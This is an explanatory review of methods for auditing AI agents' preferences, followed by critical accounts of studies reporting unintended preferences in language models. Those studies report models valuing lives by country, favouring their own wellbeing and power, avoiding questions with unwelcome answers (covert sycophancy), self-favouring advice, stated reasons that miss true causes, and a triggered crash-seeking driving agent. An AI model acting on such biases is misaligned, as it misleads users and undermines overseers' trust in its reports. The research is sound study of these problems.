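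An explanation of behaviour describes what led an agent to act as it did, or what it was trying to bring about. A fitted utility function covers only the outcomes the auditor thought to list, and an explanation can suggest outcomes missing from that list.

### Splitting an action's value into components

Designers often build a reward function by adding several parts together, such as a bonus for finishing a task and a penalty for delay. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps a separate account for each part. If r is the sum of components r_c, then

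Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c(s, a) is the total of component c that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. Comparing two actions component by component shows which part of the reward favours which action.

Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples to the laboratory. It gets 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per minute. The designers meant to deduct 2 points each time it passes close to a person, but somebody typed 20 instead. The direct route takes 4 minutes and goes through a ward, where the robot expects an average of 0.5 close passes. The route around the ward takes 12 minutes and is always empty. With a discount factor of 1, the two routes have the following values:

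| Route | Delivery | Time | Close passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 20 | −4 | −10 | 6 |
| Around the ward | 20 | −12 | 0 | 8 |
| Advantage of going around | 0 | −8 | +10 | +2 |

The robot takes the detour, delivers every sample and earns 8 points per trip. This is the most that the reward function allows, so the robot's score doesn't reveal a problem. It also has no preference cycles. But the bottom row shows that the robot spends eight extra minutes only because of the penalty for close passes. The detour scores higher than the direct route only if that penalty is above 16. With the intended penalty of 2, the direct route would earn 15 points and the robot would take it.

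The figure of −10 is a penalty multiplied by an expected number of close passes. A robot with the correct penalty of 2 would produce the same table if it wrongly expected five close passes, so the decomposition alone doesn't show whether the robot has a flawed preference or a false belief. An auditor who can read the reward function can find out by dividing the figure by the penalty, which gives the number of close passes the robot expected.

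The table also can't show anything that the reward function leaves out. If the robot blocks fire doors and no component penalises this, no column will cover fire doors. The table also won't reveal that the robot has learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Finally, the table doesn't show that a penalty of 20 is wrong, and that penalty might be right for a ward full of patients with weak immune systems.

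### Changing the situation

A counterfactual explanation shows how the situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a person who wants to know what to change after an AI system has rejected their loan application. The altered situation should be as similar as possible to the original, so that the difference between them is informative.

An auditor of the hospital's flagging model could take a patient whom the model cleared and look for the smallest edit to her record that gets her flagged. If changing her insurer is enough, the auditor has found an influence on the model's decisions that probably wasn't on anyone's list of outcomes. This influence may reflect a belief rather than a preference, since the model may have learned that patients with one insurer are ill more often.

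The best-known result for this method comes from the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship and shoots at aliens. Olson and colleagues (2021) hid the pixels showing the ship's position from an agent, then asked non-experts to identify the flaw. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeing counterfactual states raised the identification rate from 57% to 90%. This makes sense because the agent can't see its ship, so moving the ship never changes the agent's action, and a person may notice this after looking at several counterfactual states.

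This is good evidence that counterfactual states can reveal what an agent ignores. But an agent that can't see its own ship has faulty perception, and its preferences may still be exactly what its designers wanted. The result is therefore more relevant to finding bugs than to finding flawed preferences.

Counterfactuals can mislead if they propose unrealistic changes. An edited record might describe a patient who couldn't exist, and the model's response to it would be weak evidence of how it responds to real patients. Gajcin and Dusparic also argue that researchers can't simply reuse the definition developed for classifiers, because a reinforcement learning agent's action depends on its goals and plans as well as its current situation. For example, the robot may turn left because of a ward it won't reach for another two minutes.

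Wehner and colleagues (2024) compare whole courses of action, or trajectories, which suits reward functions that can't be split into components. Suppose the hospital trained a neural network to predict how staff would rate each trip, and used its output as the robot's reward. The auditor can't read a penalty directly from the network, but can have it score three versions of a trip through the ward: one with a close pass, one with nobody there, and one with nobody there and a minute's delay. If the scores are −4, 16 and 15, the network penalises one close pass as much as 20 minutes of delay.

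Comparing trips that start and end in the same situation also removes the ambiguity that potential shaping causes in inverse reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 1, potential shaping changes the total reward of a trip by Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is the same for both trips and cancels out. However, the comparison describes only the learned reward function, and the robot that the hospital trains on it may behave differently. The comparison also depends on the auditor thinking to vary the number of people.

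### Choosing which behaviour to watch

An auditor can also watch the agent, but most of its behaviour is routine. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects short video clips of an agent's most important moments. A common measure of importance is the gap between the values of the best and worst available actions.

This measure can miss a flawed preference. The gap is only 2 points when the delivery robot chooses its route, but about 20 when it is about to pass someone and could still steer clear. A summary of the robot's most important moments would show it carefully avoiding people and might leave out the detour.

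*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) instead lets the auditor choose clips from recordings of an agent driving on a simulated highway. The user picks conditions from menus, for example that the car starts in lane 2 behind another car and then changes lanes. The tool translates these into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "eventually" and "until", and finds the clips that satisfy it. In a first study, 40 people with no training in AI learned to match queries to clips and descriptions, and about 90% of them answered correctly on four of the six questions.

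A second study tested whether the tool helps people find faults. Each faulty agent combined two drivers, an ordinary one and a badly behaved one that took control after a particular trigger, such as being in lane 2 below another car. One badly behaved driver favoured the top lane, and the other tried to hit other cars. The 13 participants had all taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips.

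For the agent that came to favour the top lane, participants had to pick the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found it by querying the options, six of them as soon as they queried the right one. For the agent that tried to crash, participants watched two clips, guessed the trigger, and then checked the guess with their tool. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their guesses, and four of those six improved their scores. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user revised her guess, and her score fell.

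These numbers are very small. If the choice of tool had no effect, all four people who improved would still fall in the ASQ-IT group about 10% of the time. Rachum and colleagues point out that the HIGHLIGHTS users started with more correct guesses, which left the ASQ-IT users more room to improve. The clearest benefit of ASQ-IT was that people could look for evidence against their own guesses. All five HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they had no control over what they saw.

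The tool can search only for conditions that an expert has put in the menus. Participants in the first study asked for the car's speed and its distance from other cars, which the menus lacked. Someone looking for a fault triggered by high speed could not have asked about speed.

### Can people recognise a goal from an explanation?

Researchers often evaluate explanations of an agent's behaviour by asking people how well they understood them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation rather than whether it works. They recommend testing whether people can predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what change in the situation would make it act differently.

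Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the second of these tests with 100 members of the public. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Energy pills make the ghosts edible for a while. Each agent had a different reward:

- 1 point for each dot eaten
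- 1 point for each energy pill or edible ghost eaten
- 0.5 points for each time step survived
- minus 0.5 points for each time step survived, which rewards dying quickly.

Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

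| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
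| SARFA | A map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants did clearly better than chance on every goal only with the videos, and even then just 11 of the 100 participants got all four questions right. With the chart of expected rewards, they were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to die, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards, but they did little better than chance on the other goals. With the influence maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants seem to have assumed that an agent looks at what a person with the same goal would look at.

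The agent that was trying to die matters most for an audit, because nobody would want its preference in a real product. Even with the videos, participants recognised it only 45% of the time, and in 21% of their answers they said it was trying to survive.

The last column supports Gyevnar and Towers' objection. People thought they understood the next-action descriptions about as well as the video, yet they were right only about half as often. They were confident in 220 of their 400 answers about these descriptions, but only about 28% of those 220 were correct.

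The participants spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, and several said it was confusing. A trained auditor who studies one agent for a week should do better. The best method worked by showing people more of the agent's behaviour, and the study didn't include a group who watched ordinary recordings of the agents playing, so it is hard to say how much the method explained.

### Scoring explanations by whether they help with repairs

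Identifying an agent's goal from a list of four is easier than working out what is wrong with an agent without a list. Rachum and colleagues therefore propose EvalXRL, a benchmark that scores an explanation method by whether it helps a code-writing language model fix a broken agent. The benchmark uses a language model because hiring people for every test would be slow and expensive.

1. Train an agent, then introduce a known fault into its training code or environment.
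2. Give the coding model the broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows.
3. Let it change the code, retrain the agent and submit a repaired version.
4. Measure the repaired agent's performance, P_post, in a copy of the environment that the coding model can't alter.

The repair score is

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where P_clean is the performance of an agent without the fault. If the broken agent scores 20, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair score is 0.75. If the coding model reaches 0.60 without any explanation method, the method gets credit only for the remaining 0.15. At the other extreme, the coding model receives a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough upper limit on how much an explanation could help.

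Some of the planned faults produce similar behaviour. In a small grid world, an agent should cross the grid to reach a treasure worth 10 points instead of settling for one worth 1. One fault cuts the large treasure's reward to 1.5 points, which gives the agent a flawed preference. Another lowers the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so 10 points two steps away are worth 0.9 now. Both agents stay near the small treasures. Reward decomposition should help identify the first fault, since it would show the large treasure contributing too little even when it is close.

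Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to make repairs worse, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. Their first paper contains only the design and hypotheses. The comparison with unaided repair will be important because in ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark for explanations of language models, no tested method did better than giving no explanation.

A good repair score also wouldn't prove that anyone had understood the fault, because the coding model has the source code and may fix the reward function by detecting an odd number in it. The scores will depend on how well the researchers present each method to the model, and methods that suit a language model may not suit people.

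### What the learned values leave out

Many agents choose actions by learning a value for each one. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that it is not possible in general to infer an agent's intentions from these values afterwards.

In the paper's example, the agent starts at a point with two exits, up and down. After either exit it makes one more choice, which earns 2 points if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so both exits are worth 2. An auditor who sees that the agent values its starting position at 2 can't tell whether it expects to go up or down. The same problem arises wherever several policies are equally good, and no method that uses only the learned values can solve it, because those values don't show which policy the agent expects to follow.

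Running the agent in a simulator shows where its actions lead, which may differ from what it learned to expect, for example if the simulator differs from the training environment or if the training data were poor. Yau and colleagues trained one agent to play blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped taking cards too early. The researchers had recorded its expectations, which showed that it overestimated how often it would go over 21. An auditor who saw only its cautious play might have concluded that it disliked risk.

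To record expectations, the researchers keep a second table during training, the belief map H. For each action in each situation, H lists how often the agent expects to reach every later situation and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates the value of an action, the same rule updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ].

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the agent values most there, and 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current situation and action. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing the results always gives the exact learned value.

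Unlike reward decomposition, a belief map would show whether the delivery robot expected 0.5 close passes or five, and so whether the penalty or the expectation was wrong. But someone has to decide to keep the map before training starts. The exact guarantee also holds only for agents that store their values in a table. It does not hold for neural networks, which start from random values, although the method still gave useful results in the researchers' experiments.

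### The agent's own account

An auditor could ask a language model to describe its preferences. In their diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues asked models how they weighed missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals, both for a condition in general and for particular patients. They calculated the share of each model's decisions that its reported costs explain. For comparison, the last column of the table repeats the shares explained by the inferred costs.

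| Model | Costs reported for the condition | Costs reported for the patient | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

For diabetes, none of the decisions GPT-5 made with minimal reasoning were the ones implied by how bad it rated misses and false alarms. Models also tended to rate a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Suppose the hospital's model reports that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm but acts as if it were only three times as bad. The hospital will expect it to flag everyone whose risk is above 9%, but it will flag only people whose risk is above 25%.

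The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. Even so, in three of the four medical domains, Llama's reported costs for individual patients matched more of its decisions than the inferred costs did. This is possible because the fitting method maximises the probability of the decisions, which isn't quite the same as maximising the number of matches.

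Some of the gap may also come from the reported probabilities. If a model reports higher risks than it believes, the inferred ratio will be too low, and a truthful report of its costs will look exaggerated. This seems unlikely to explain a match rate of 24%, but it could account for some of the smaller differences.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) examined the reasons language models give for their choices. They had four models, each with and without reasoning, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option in a pair was better on every attribute, and the model had to name the one that mattered most to its choice.

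The researchers fitted a random utility model to the choices:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f,

where d_f is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The attribute with the largest β_f d_f in favour of the predicted choice is the inferred reason. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1.5 and safety 2, so safety is the inferred reason for choosing A, even though efficacy has the greater weight.

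The fitted models predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems, but the language models named the inferred attribute only 61.0% of the time. Some of these disagreements were close calls, where the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The named and inferred attributes differed in 42.0% of such cases, compared with 11.0% when one contribution clearly dominated. A language model may also name the attribute it generally gives the most weight, which in the example would be efficacy, instead of the one that decided this choice.

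The stated reasons were far from random. When the researchers replaced durability with an attribute irrelevant to the choice, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

Freedman and Toni then tested whether the stated or inferred reasons better explained the model's choices. In 314 cases where the two differed, they removed one attribute at a time from the description of the options. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of the cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. The fitted model was therefore better at identifying what affected the choice, though the stated reason often affected it too.

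### Testing what an explanation predicts

An auditor should treat any explanation of an agent's behaviour, whether a chart, a video or the agent's own words, as a hypothesis and test what it predicts in a situation that nobody has tried yet. The most useful tests are the ones where rival explanations predict different actions.

Suppose the delivery robot reports that it takes the long route to avoid people, and the auditor can't see its reward function. The penalty for close passes may be too heavy, or the penalty may be as intended but the robot expects a crowded ward. The robot's map may also wrongly show the ward as closed, in which case its stated reason is false. To help tell these explanations apart, the auditor can, before the robot sets off, tell it how many people it will pass.

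| Hypothesis | Nobody in the ward | One close pass |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | Through the ward (16 against 8) | Around it (−4 against 8) |
| Penalty of 2, but the robot expects five close passes | Through the ward (16 against 8) | Through the ward (14 against 8) |
| The map shows the ward as closed | Around it | Around it |

Testing the robot only with an empty ward would rule out a faulty map but wouldn't distinguish between the other two hypotheses. If the robot goes through the empty ward and around the occupied one, the auditor can conclude that it treats one close pass as worse than eight minutes of delay. To find out how much worse, the auditor would have to lengthen the detour until the robot changed its route.

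## Unintended preferences reported in language models

Researchers have applied these methods to widely used language models and reported several preferences that nobody seems to have intended. Some models appear to value lives in one country more than lives in another, to avoid tedious work and questions with unwelcome answers, and to favour products that share their name. There is rarely any doubt that the models gave the reported answers, but it is often unclear what those answers show about their preferences.

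### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o compare outcomes such as saving 600 terminally ill people from one country and saving 500 from another. They concluded that the model would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. They add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

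GPT-4o never stated this rate. The researchers first used their Thurstone fit to give each outcome, such as saving 100 people from Japan, its own utility. They then fitted a curve to the utilities for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X,

where N is the number of people saved. The intercept b_X is the utility of saving one person, because ln 1 = 0. The slope a_X measures how much the number of people matters, since every tenfold increase in N adds 2.3 × a_X to the utility.

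To find how many Americans the model treats as equal to one Japanese person, we set the two utilities equal and solve for N:

a_US ln N + b_US = b_Japan

N = e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US).

If the slope is 0.2 and saving one Japanese person has a utility 0.46 higher than saving one American, the rate is e^(0.46/0.2), or about 10. Small errors in the gap change the rate a lot because the gap is in an exponent. An error of 0.5 multiplies or divides the rate by e^2.5, or about 12, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to about 120.

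The curves often fitted very well, and Mazeika and colleagues dropped any with a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve at that limit typically misses its points by about 0.22. With a slope of 0.2, an error of that size in the intercept would change the rate threefold, though fitting the curve to many quantities should reduce that error. A close fit does not rule out an error that shifts all of one country's utilities together, because the curve would shift with them and fit just as well.

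The exchange rate depends as much on the slope as on the utility gap. A rate of 10 means that saving one Japanese person instead of one American raises the model's utility as much as saving ten Americans instead of one. If utility rises only slightly with the number of people saved, even a weak preference between countries will produce an extreme rate. Halving the slope in the example to 0.1 raises the rate from 10 to 100, though the utility gap between one American and one Japanese person hasn't changed.

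If the two slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake. Suppose the Japanese curve has a slope of 0.25 and the American curve still has a slope of 0.2. One Japanese life still equals 10 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives now equal about 56,000 American lives, or 56 for each Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions into a single rate, which hides this variation.

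An auditor can check a rate by asking the model about it directly. If the rate is 10, the model should be nearly indifferent between saving one Japanese person and saving ten Americans.

### The dispute over what the question measured

The prompt described the two options as observations about the state of the world and asked GPT-4o which implied state it would prefer. A critic argued in an online discussion of the paper that a model could read this as a choice between two pieces of news rather than a choice of whom to save.

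In the critic's example, news that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is simply good, because the disease is common there. The same news from the United States is also a sign that malaria may be spreading there. Suppose each survival is worth 10 points, an outbreak is worth −100 points, and the American news raises the probability of an outbreak by 5 percentage points. The American news is then worth 5 points. A model that valued both lives equally would prefer the Nigerian news, and someone using the method would conclude that it values Nigerian lives more.

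The critic reran the experiment with the researchers' code, then changed the question so that each option also stated who would die. For example, in one option 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and in the other 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. This change made GPT-4o's exchange rates much less extreme.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
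|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | About 12 | About 2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

With the original wording and one order of the options, GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, chose receiving $30 over saving a person's life 68% of the time. When asked to explain, it wrote that the money would benefit it directly and gave no indication that the person would die as a result. When the critic spelled out that the person would die, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time.

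The paper's first author could not reproduce the original preference for $30, and the critic later found that the model's probabilities changed between runs. The author also pointed out that nearly all sums of money ranked below lives in the fitted utilities, so this one comparison had little bearing on the exchange rates.

On the main point, the author replied that the researchers had deliberately asked about states of the world relative to a normal baseline. He thought it fair to say the results showed models valuing lives in one country above lives in another. He also argued that the malaria example didn't apply, because people everywhere die of terminal illness, and that adding the words "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the size of the utilities. He thought the utilities could change when each option states who dies, because the options then describe different states of the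 world.

This reply supports using the method to measure how GPT-4o responds to a particular question. It doesn't support the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person, because a model that really had to choose would know that the other group would die. The critic's wording is closer to that situation and gives a rate of 1.7. Given the noise, the critic doubted that the remaining differences could be distinguished from equal treatment.

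The new wording puts both numbers in each option, which may make GPT-4o give them more weight without changing how it compares the countries. If the slope doubled and the gap between countries stayed the same, a rate of 10 would fall to about 3. An auditor should therefore report the gap and the slope separately to show which one changed.

The critic also noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked obvious pairs in the wrong order, such as $600,000 above $800,000. The first author attributed this to noise and the limited number of pairs tested. When the researchers asked about every pair, the sums of money were often in the right order. Using a single curve for each country from the start, as the critic suggested, would prevent some of these errors but would assume the shape the researchers wanted to test.

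The first author accepted that the models do not have a single utility function. He reported that letting a model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one. A later replication used a similar method on newer models and extended it to race and sex. Only one of the models tested treated the groups roughly equally. This suggests that unequal rates are not unique to GPT-4o. But because the method was similar, the replication doesn't settle whether models read the question as being about news or about whom to save.

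### Human and AI wellbeing

Mazeika and colleagues used the same curves to compare how GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of particular people, itself and other AI systems. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year of life in full health, and varied the number each received. They inferred that GPT-4o is selfish, because it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

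The outcomes that concerned GPT-4o itself used the word "you". In a smaller experiment, the critic tested whether GPT-4o mini takes "you" to mean an AI. The model valued extra healthy years most when they went to "you", much less when a note said that "you" meant an AI assistant, and much less again when they went to an AI assistant that the question didn't call "you".

Part of the apparent selfishness may therefore come from the model reading "you" as a person, as in most human writing. But the last comparison also suggests that GPT-4o mini gives extra weight to an AI when the question identifies it as "you". This evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim about GPT-4o, since the critic tested a smaller model with only some of the original recipients. It's also unclear what a year in full health would mean for a language model, so any exchange rate is hard to interpret.

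### Politics and power

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose among 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions while imitating more than 30 politicians and party averages. Most models had similar political preferences, which the researchers interpret as left-leaning.

The comparison depends on how well Llama imitates politicians. If it exaggerates the views of one party, every model will look further from that party than it is. The similarity between the models doesn't depend on Llama's imitations, because the researchers calculated it from the models' own answers. They suggest that the models are similar because they were trained on much of the same text.

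To test for a preference for power, the researchers scored each of their 500 outcomes by how much power it would give an AI, then compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion. Most of the more capable models strongly disfavoured coercive power, though a few did not.

Such a correlation is weak evidence that models seek power for its own sake. The list includes receiving $500,000 and becoming Google's chief technology officer. Both bring power, but people in the training text also tend to want them for other reasons. A better test would hold the appeal of an outcome constant and vary only the power it brings, for example by offering the same salary for jobs with different amounts of authority.

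### Avoiding tedious work

All these answers concern hypothetical outcomes. Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. One experiment tested whether models avoid tedium. Its tasks included three tedious ones (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

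In each trial, the model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, such as sorting 20 words or sorting 40. Most tasks ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160, and each model made 900 choices.

A preference for short tasks could be a preference for writing less. The researchers therefore estimated how often each model chose the shorter version at different output lengths, then subtracted its average rate for creative tasks from its average rate for tedious ones. A model that chose the shorter version for 80% of tedious tasks and 50% of creative tasks of similar length would have a difference of 30 percentage points.

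The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that didn't reason. More capable non-reasoning models were mainly more likely to choose short tedious tasks, while more capable reasoning models were also more likely to choose long creative ones.

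Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain this result, because developers want models that will do tedious work for their customers. But the tasks also differ in whether they have a single right answer. Each extra temperature conversion is another chance to make a mistake, while a longer list of metaphors gives the user more to choose from. A model that prefers to be accurate and useful might therefore choose fewer conversions and more metaphors even if it has no aversion to tedium.

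The increase with capability is some evidence against this explanation, since more capable models should make fewer mistakes in a list of conversions. But they may also be better at recognising that long lists are error-prone. An auditor could separate the two explanations with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying the same word many times.

The researchers measured effort by the number of tokens a model wrote, including its reasoning, and acknowledge that this may not capture everything that makes a task demanding. Their experiment also gave models an explicit choice of how much work to do, which users seldom offer. Finding out whether a model works less carefully on a tedious task it can't avoid would require a separate test of performance.

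### Questions that resemble the models' free writing

To find out what models do without instructions, Wang and colleagues told 20 models that they had free time and could write about anything. Each model wrote 20 essays. Llama 3.3 70B classified 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative". The most common subjects were memory, with 38 essays, and attention, with 28.

The researchers then used a language model to write 20 questions that would draw out similar essays. They called these "leisure" questions and compared them with 180 real questions from Quora, 20 from each of nine types, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and product recommendations. Each model made 900 choices between questions of different types.

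Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine types of real question, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale used in chess. For most models, the gap between the most and least preferred types was over 600 points, so a model would choose the preferred type about 97% of the time. After leisure, models preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models ranked recommendations and ethical judgments low.

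Wang and colleagues describe the preference for leisure as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't explain it. They point out that developers reward models heavily for helping with practical problems such as coding, yet the models preferred abstract reflection to helping someone fix a computer. However, the researchers could not test versions of the models from before assistant training, so they don't know when in training the preference arose.

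The comparison also confounds subject with authorship, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others on Quora. In an analysis of 514 questions, the same models preferred well-written ones, so some of their apparent interest in memory and attention may be a preference for clear or familiar prose. Having the model that wrote the leisure questions rewrite the Quora questions, without changing their subjects, would show how much of the gap remains.

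The essays also may not show what models do with free time in general. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the models free time with web access and a computer for running programs, and the models behaved less alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy. The shared taste for contemplation in the essays may therefore partly reflect what an essay on any subject usually looks like.

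The models agreed less about professional work. Given pairs of tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations, they tended to prefer tasks in professional, scientific and technical services and to avoid those in real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. Correlations between models' rankings of the nine sectors were about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with a median of 0.79 for the types of question. Wang and colleagues caution that other differences between the tasks may explain these preferences. For example, a model may choose an engineering task over a real-estate task because the instructions are clearer.

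### Avoiding questions with unwelcome answers

In the analysis of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues also tested which features make models prefer or avoid a question. They had the models label each question on 15 features, including how useful an answer could be and how likely it was that the asker would find an honest answer unwelcome. They then estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant.

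| Feature of the question | Effect on Elo score | Approximate effect on the odds of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 3.2 times higher |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 2 times lower |
| An honest answer is likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 6 times lower |
| Obscene | −463 | 14 times lower |

Models' preferences for helpful and harmless answers are intended. Their tendency to avoid questions with unwelcome answers is more worrying because it could conflict with honesty. Given two otherwise equally attractive questions, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. They suggest that training may have replaced the open flattery common in earlier models with a tendency to avoid unflattering subjects.

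This interpretation goes beyond the experiment, in which the models chose which of two questions to answer. A model that prefers the easier conversation may still answer honestly when a user asks only the difficult question. In the hospital, a patient who asks whether her symptoms could be cancer doesn't offer the model another question. To find evidence of sycophancy there, an auditor would have to compare the model's answers in frightening and reassuring cases and check whether it becomes vague or leaves out bad news.

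Labelling is another weakness. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' labels scored 0.57 overall and between 0.30 and 0.82 for individual features. Questions with unwelcome answers may also tend to be ones that models can't answer well, which the labels don't capture. Someone who asks whether a former partner will come back may not like the honest answer, but the model also lacks the information to give one. If models avoid such questions for that reason, some of the avoidance could look like an aversion to unwelcome truths.

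Models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Wang and colleagues think this matters less here than in most evaluations, because the models had to do what they chose and it was seldom obvious which choice the researchers would approve of. That seems right for questions about memory or real estate. It is less convincing for obscene or harmful questions, where a model could easily guess which choice would look better.

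### Preference for oneself

A model's preferences can also change with what it identifies itself as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with eight widely used models and about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model received the names of two language models and a list of positive words, such as "love", and negative words, such as "war", and had to write one of the names after each word.

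GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves when the researchers tested them through the companies' public websites. Depending on the pair of models, 87% to 98% of the answers paired the model's own name with a positive word or its rival's name with a negative one. With no preference, the figure would be 50%.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, the preference disappeared. The website adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The programming interface doesn't add these instructions, and without them GPT-4o could be unsure what it was. When researchers asked it which version of Claude it was, it readily answered Claude 2.0.

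This let Lehr and colleagues assign the model an identity and see what changed. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT.

| What the researchers told GPT-4o it was | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| The rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o favoured whichever model it was told it was. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly in comparisons with Claude, but in comparisons with GPT, a false identity removed most of its preference for Gemini and did not reverse it. Models from four other families also favoured their true identity, and a false identity weakened or reversed the preference. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, which could not have appeared in the models' training data.

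"You are ChatGPT" may prompt the model to play the part of a company's assistant, which would be expected to speak well of its company. To address this, Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preference did not change, and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly. This is some evidence against role-playing, but a model could play a loyal assistant and still treat its answers as unbiased.

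In another test, telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often made it favour the other model more, so merely mentioning ChatGPT doesn't explain the effect. When the choice was between words such as "me" and "them", models paired "me" with positive words even without a system prompt to assign them an identity. They may have learned this association from text in which people write favourably about themselves. Lehr and colleagues do not claim that the models have a human sense of self.

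This result may also help explain GPT-4o's apparent selfishness about wellbeing. If a model associates "me" with good things before it has learned what it is, it may favour outcomes that benefit "you" without specifically valuing AI systems.

Choosing words for a list has no obvious consequences, so the researchers also asked the models for advice on realistic decisions about hiring a marketing manager, buying security software and using a medical chatbot. The job candidate had praised one language model and dismissed its rival, and the software and chatbot each ran on one of two models. In 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned identity.

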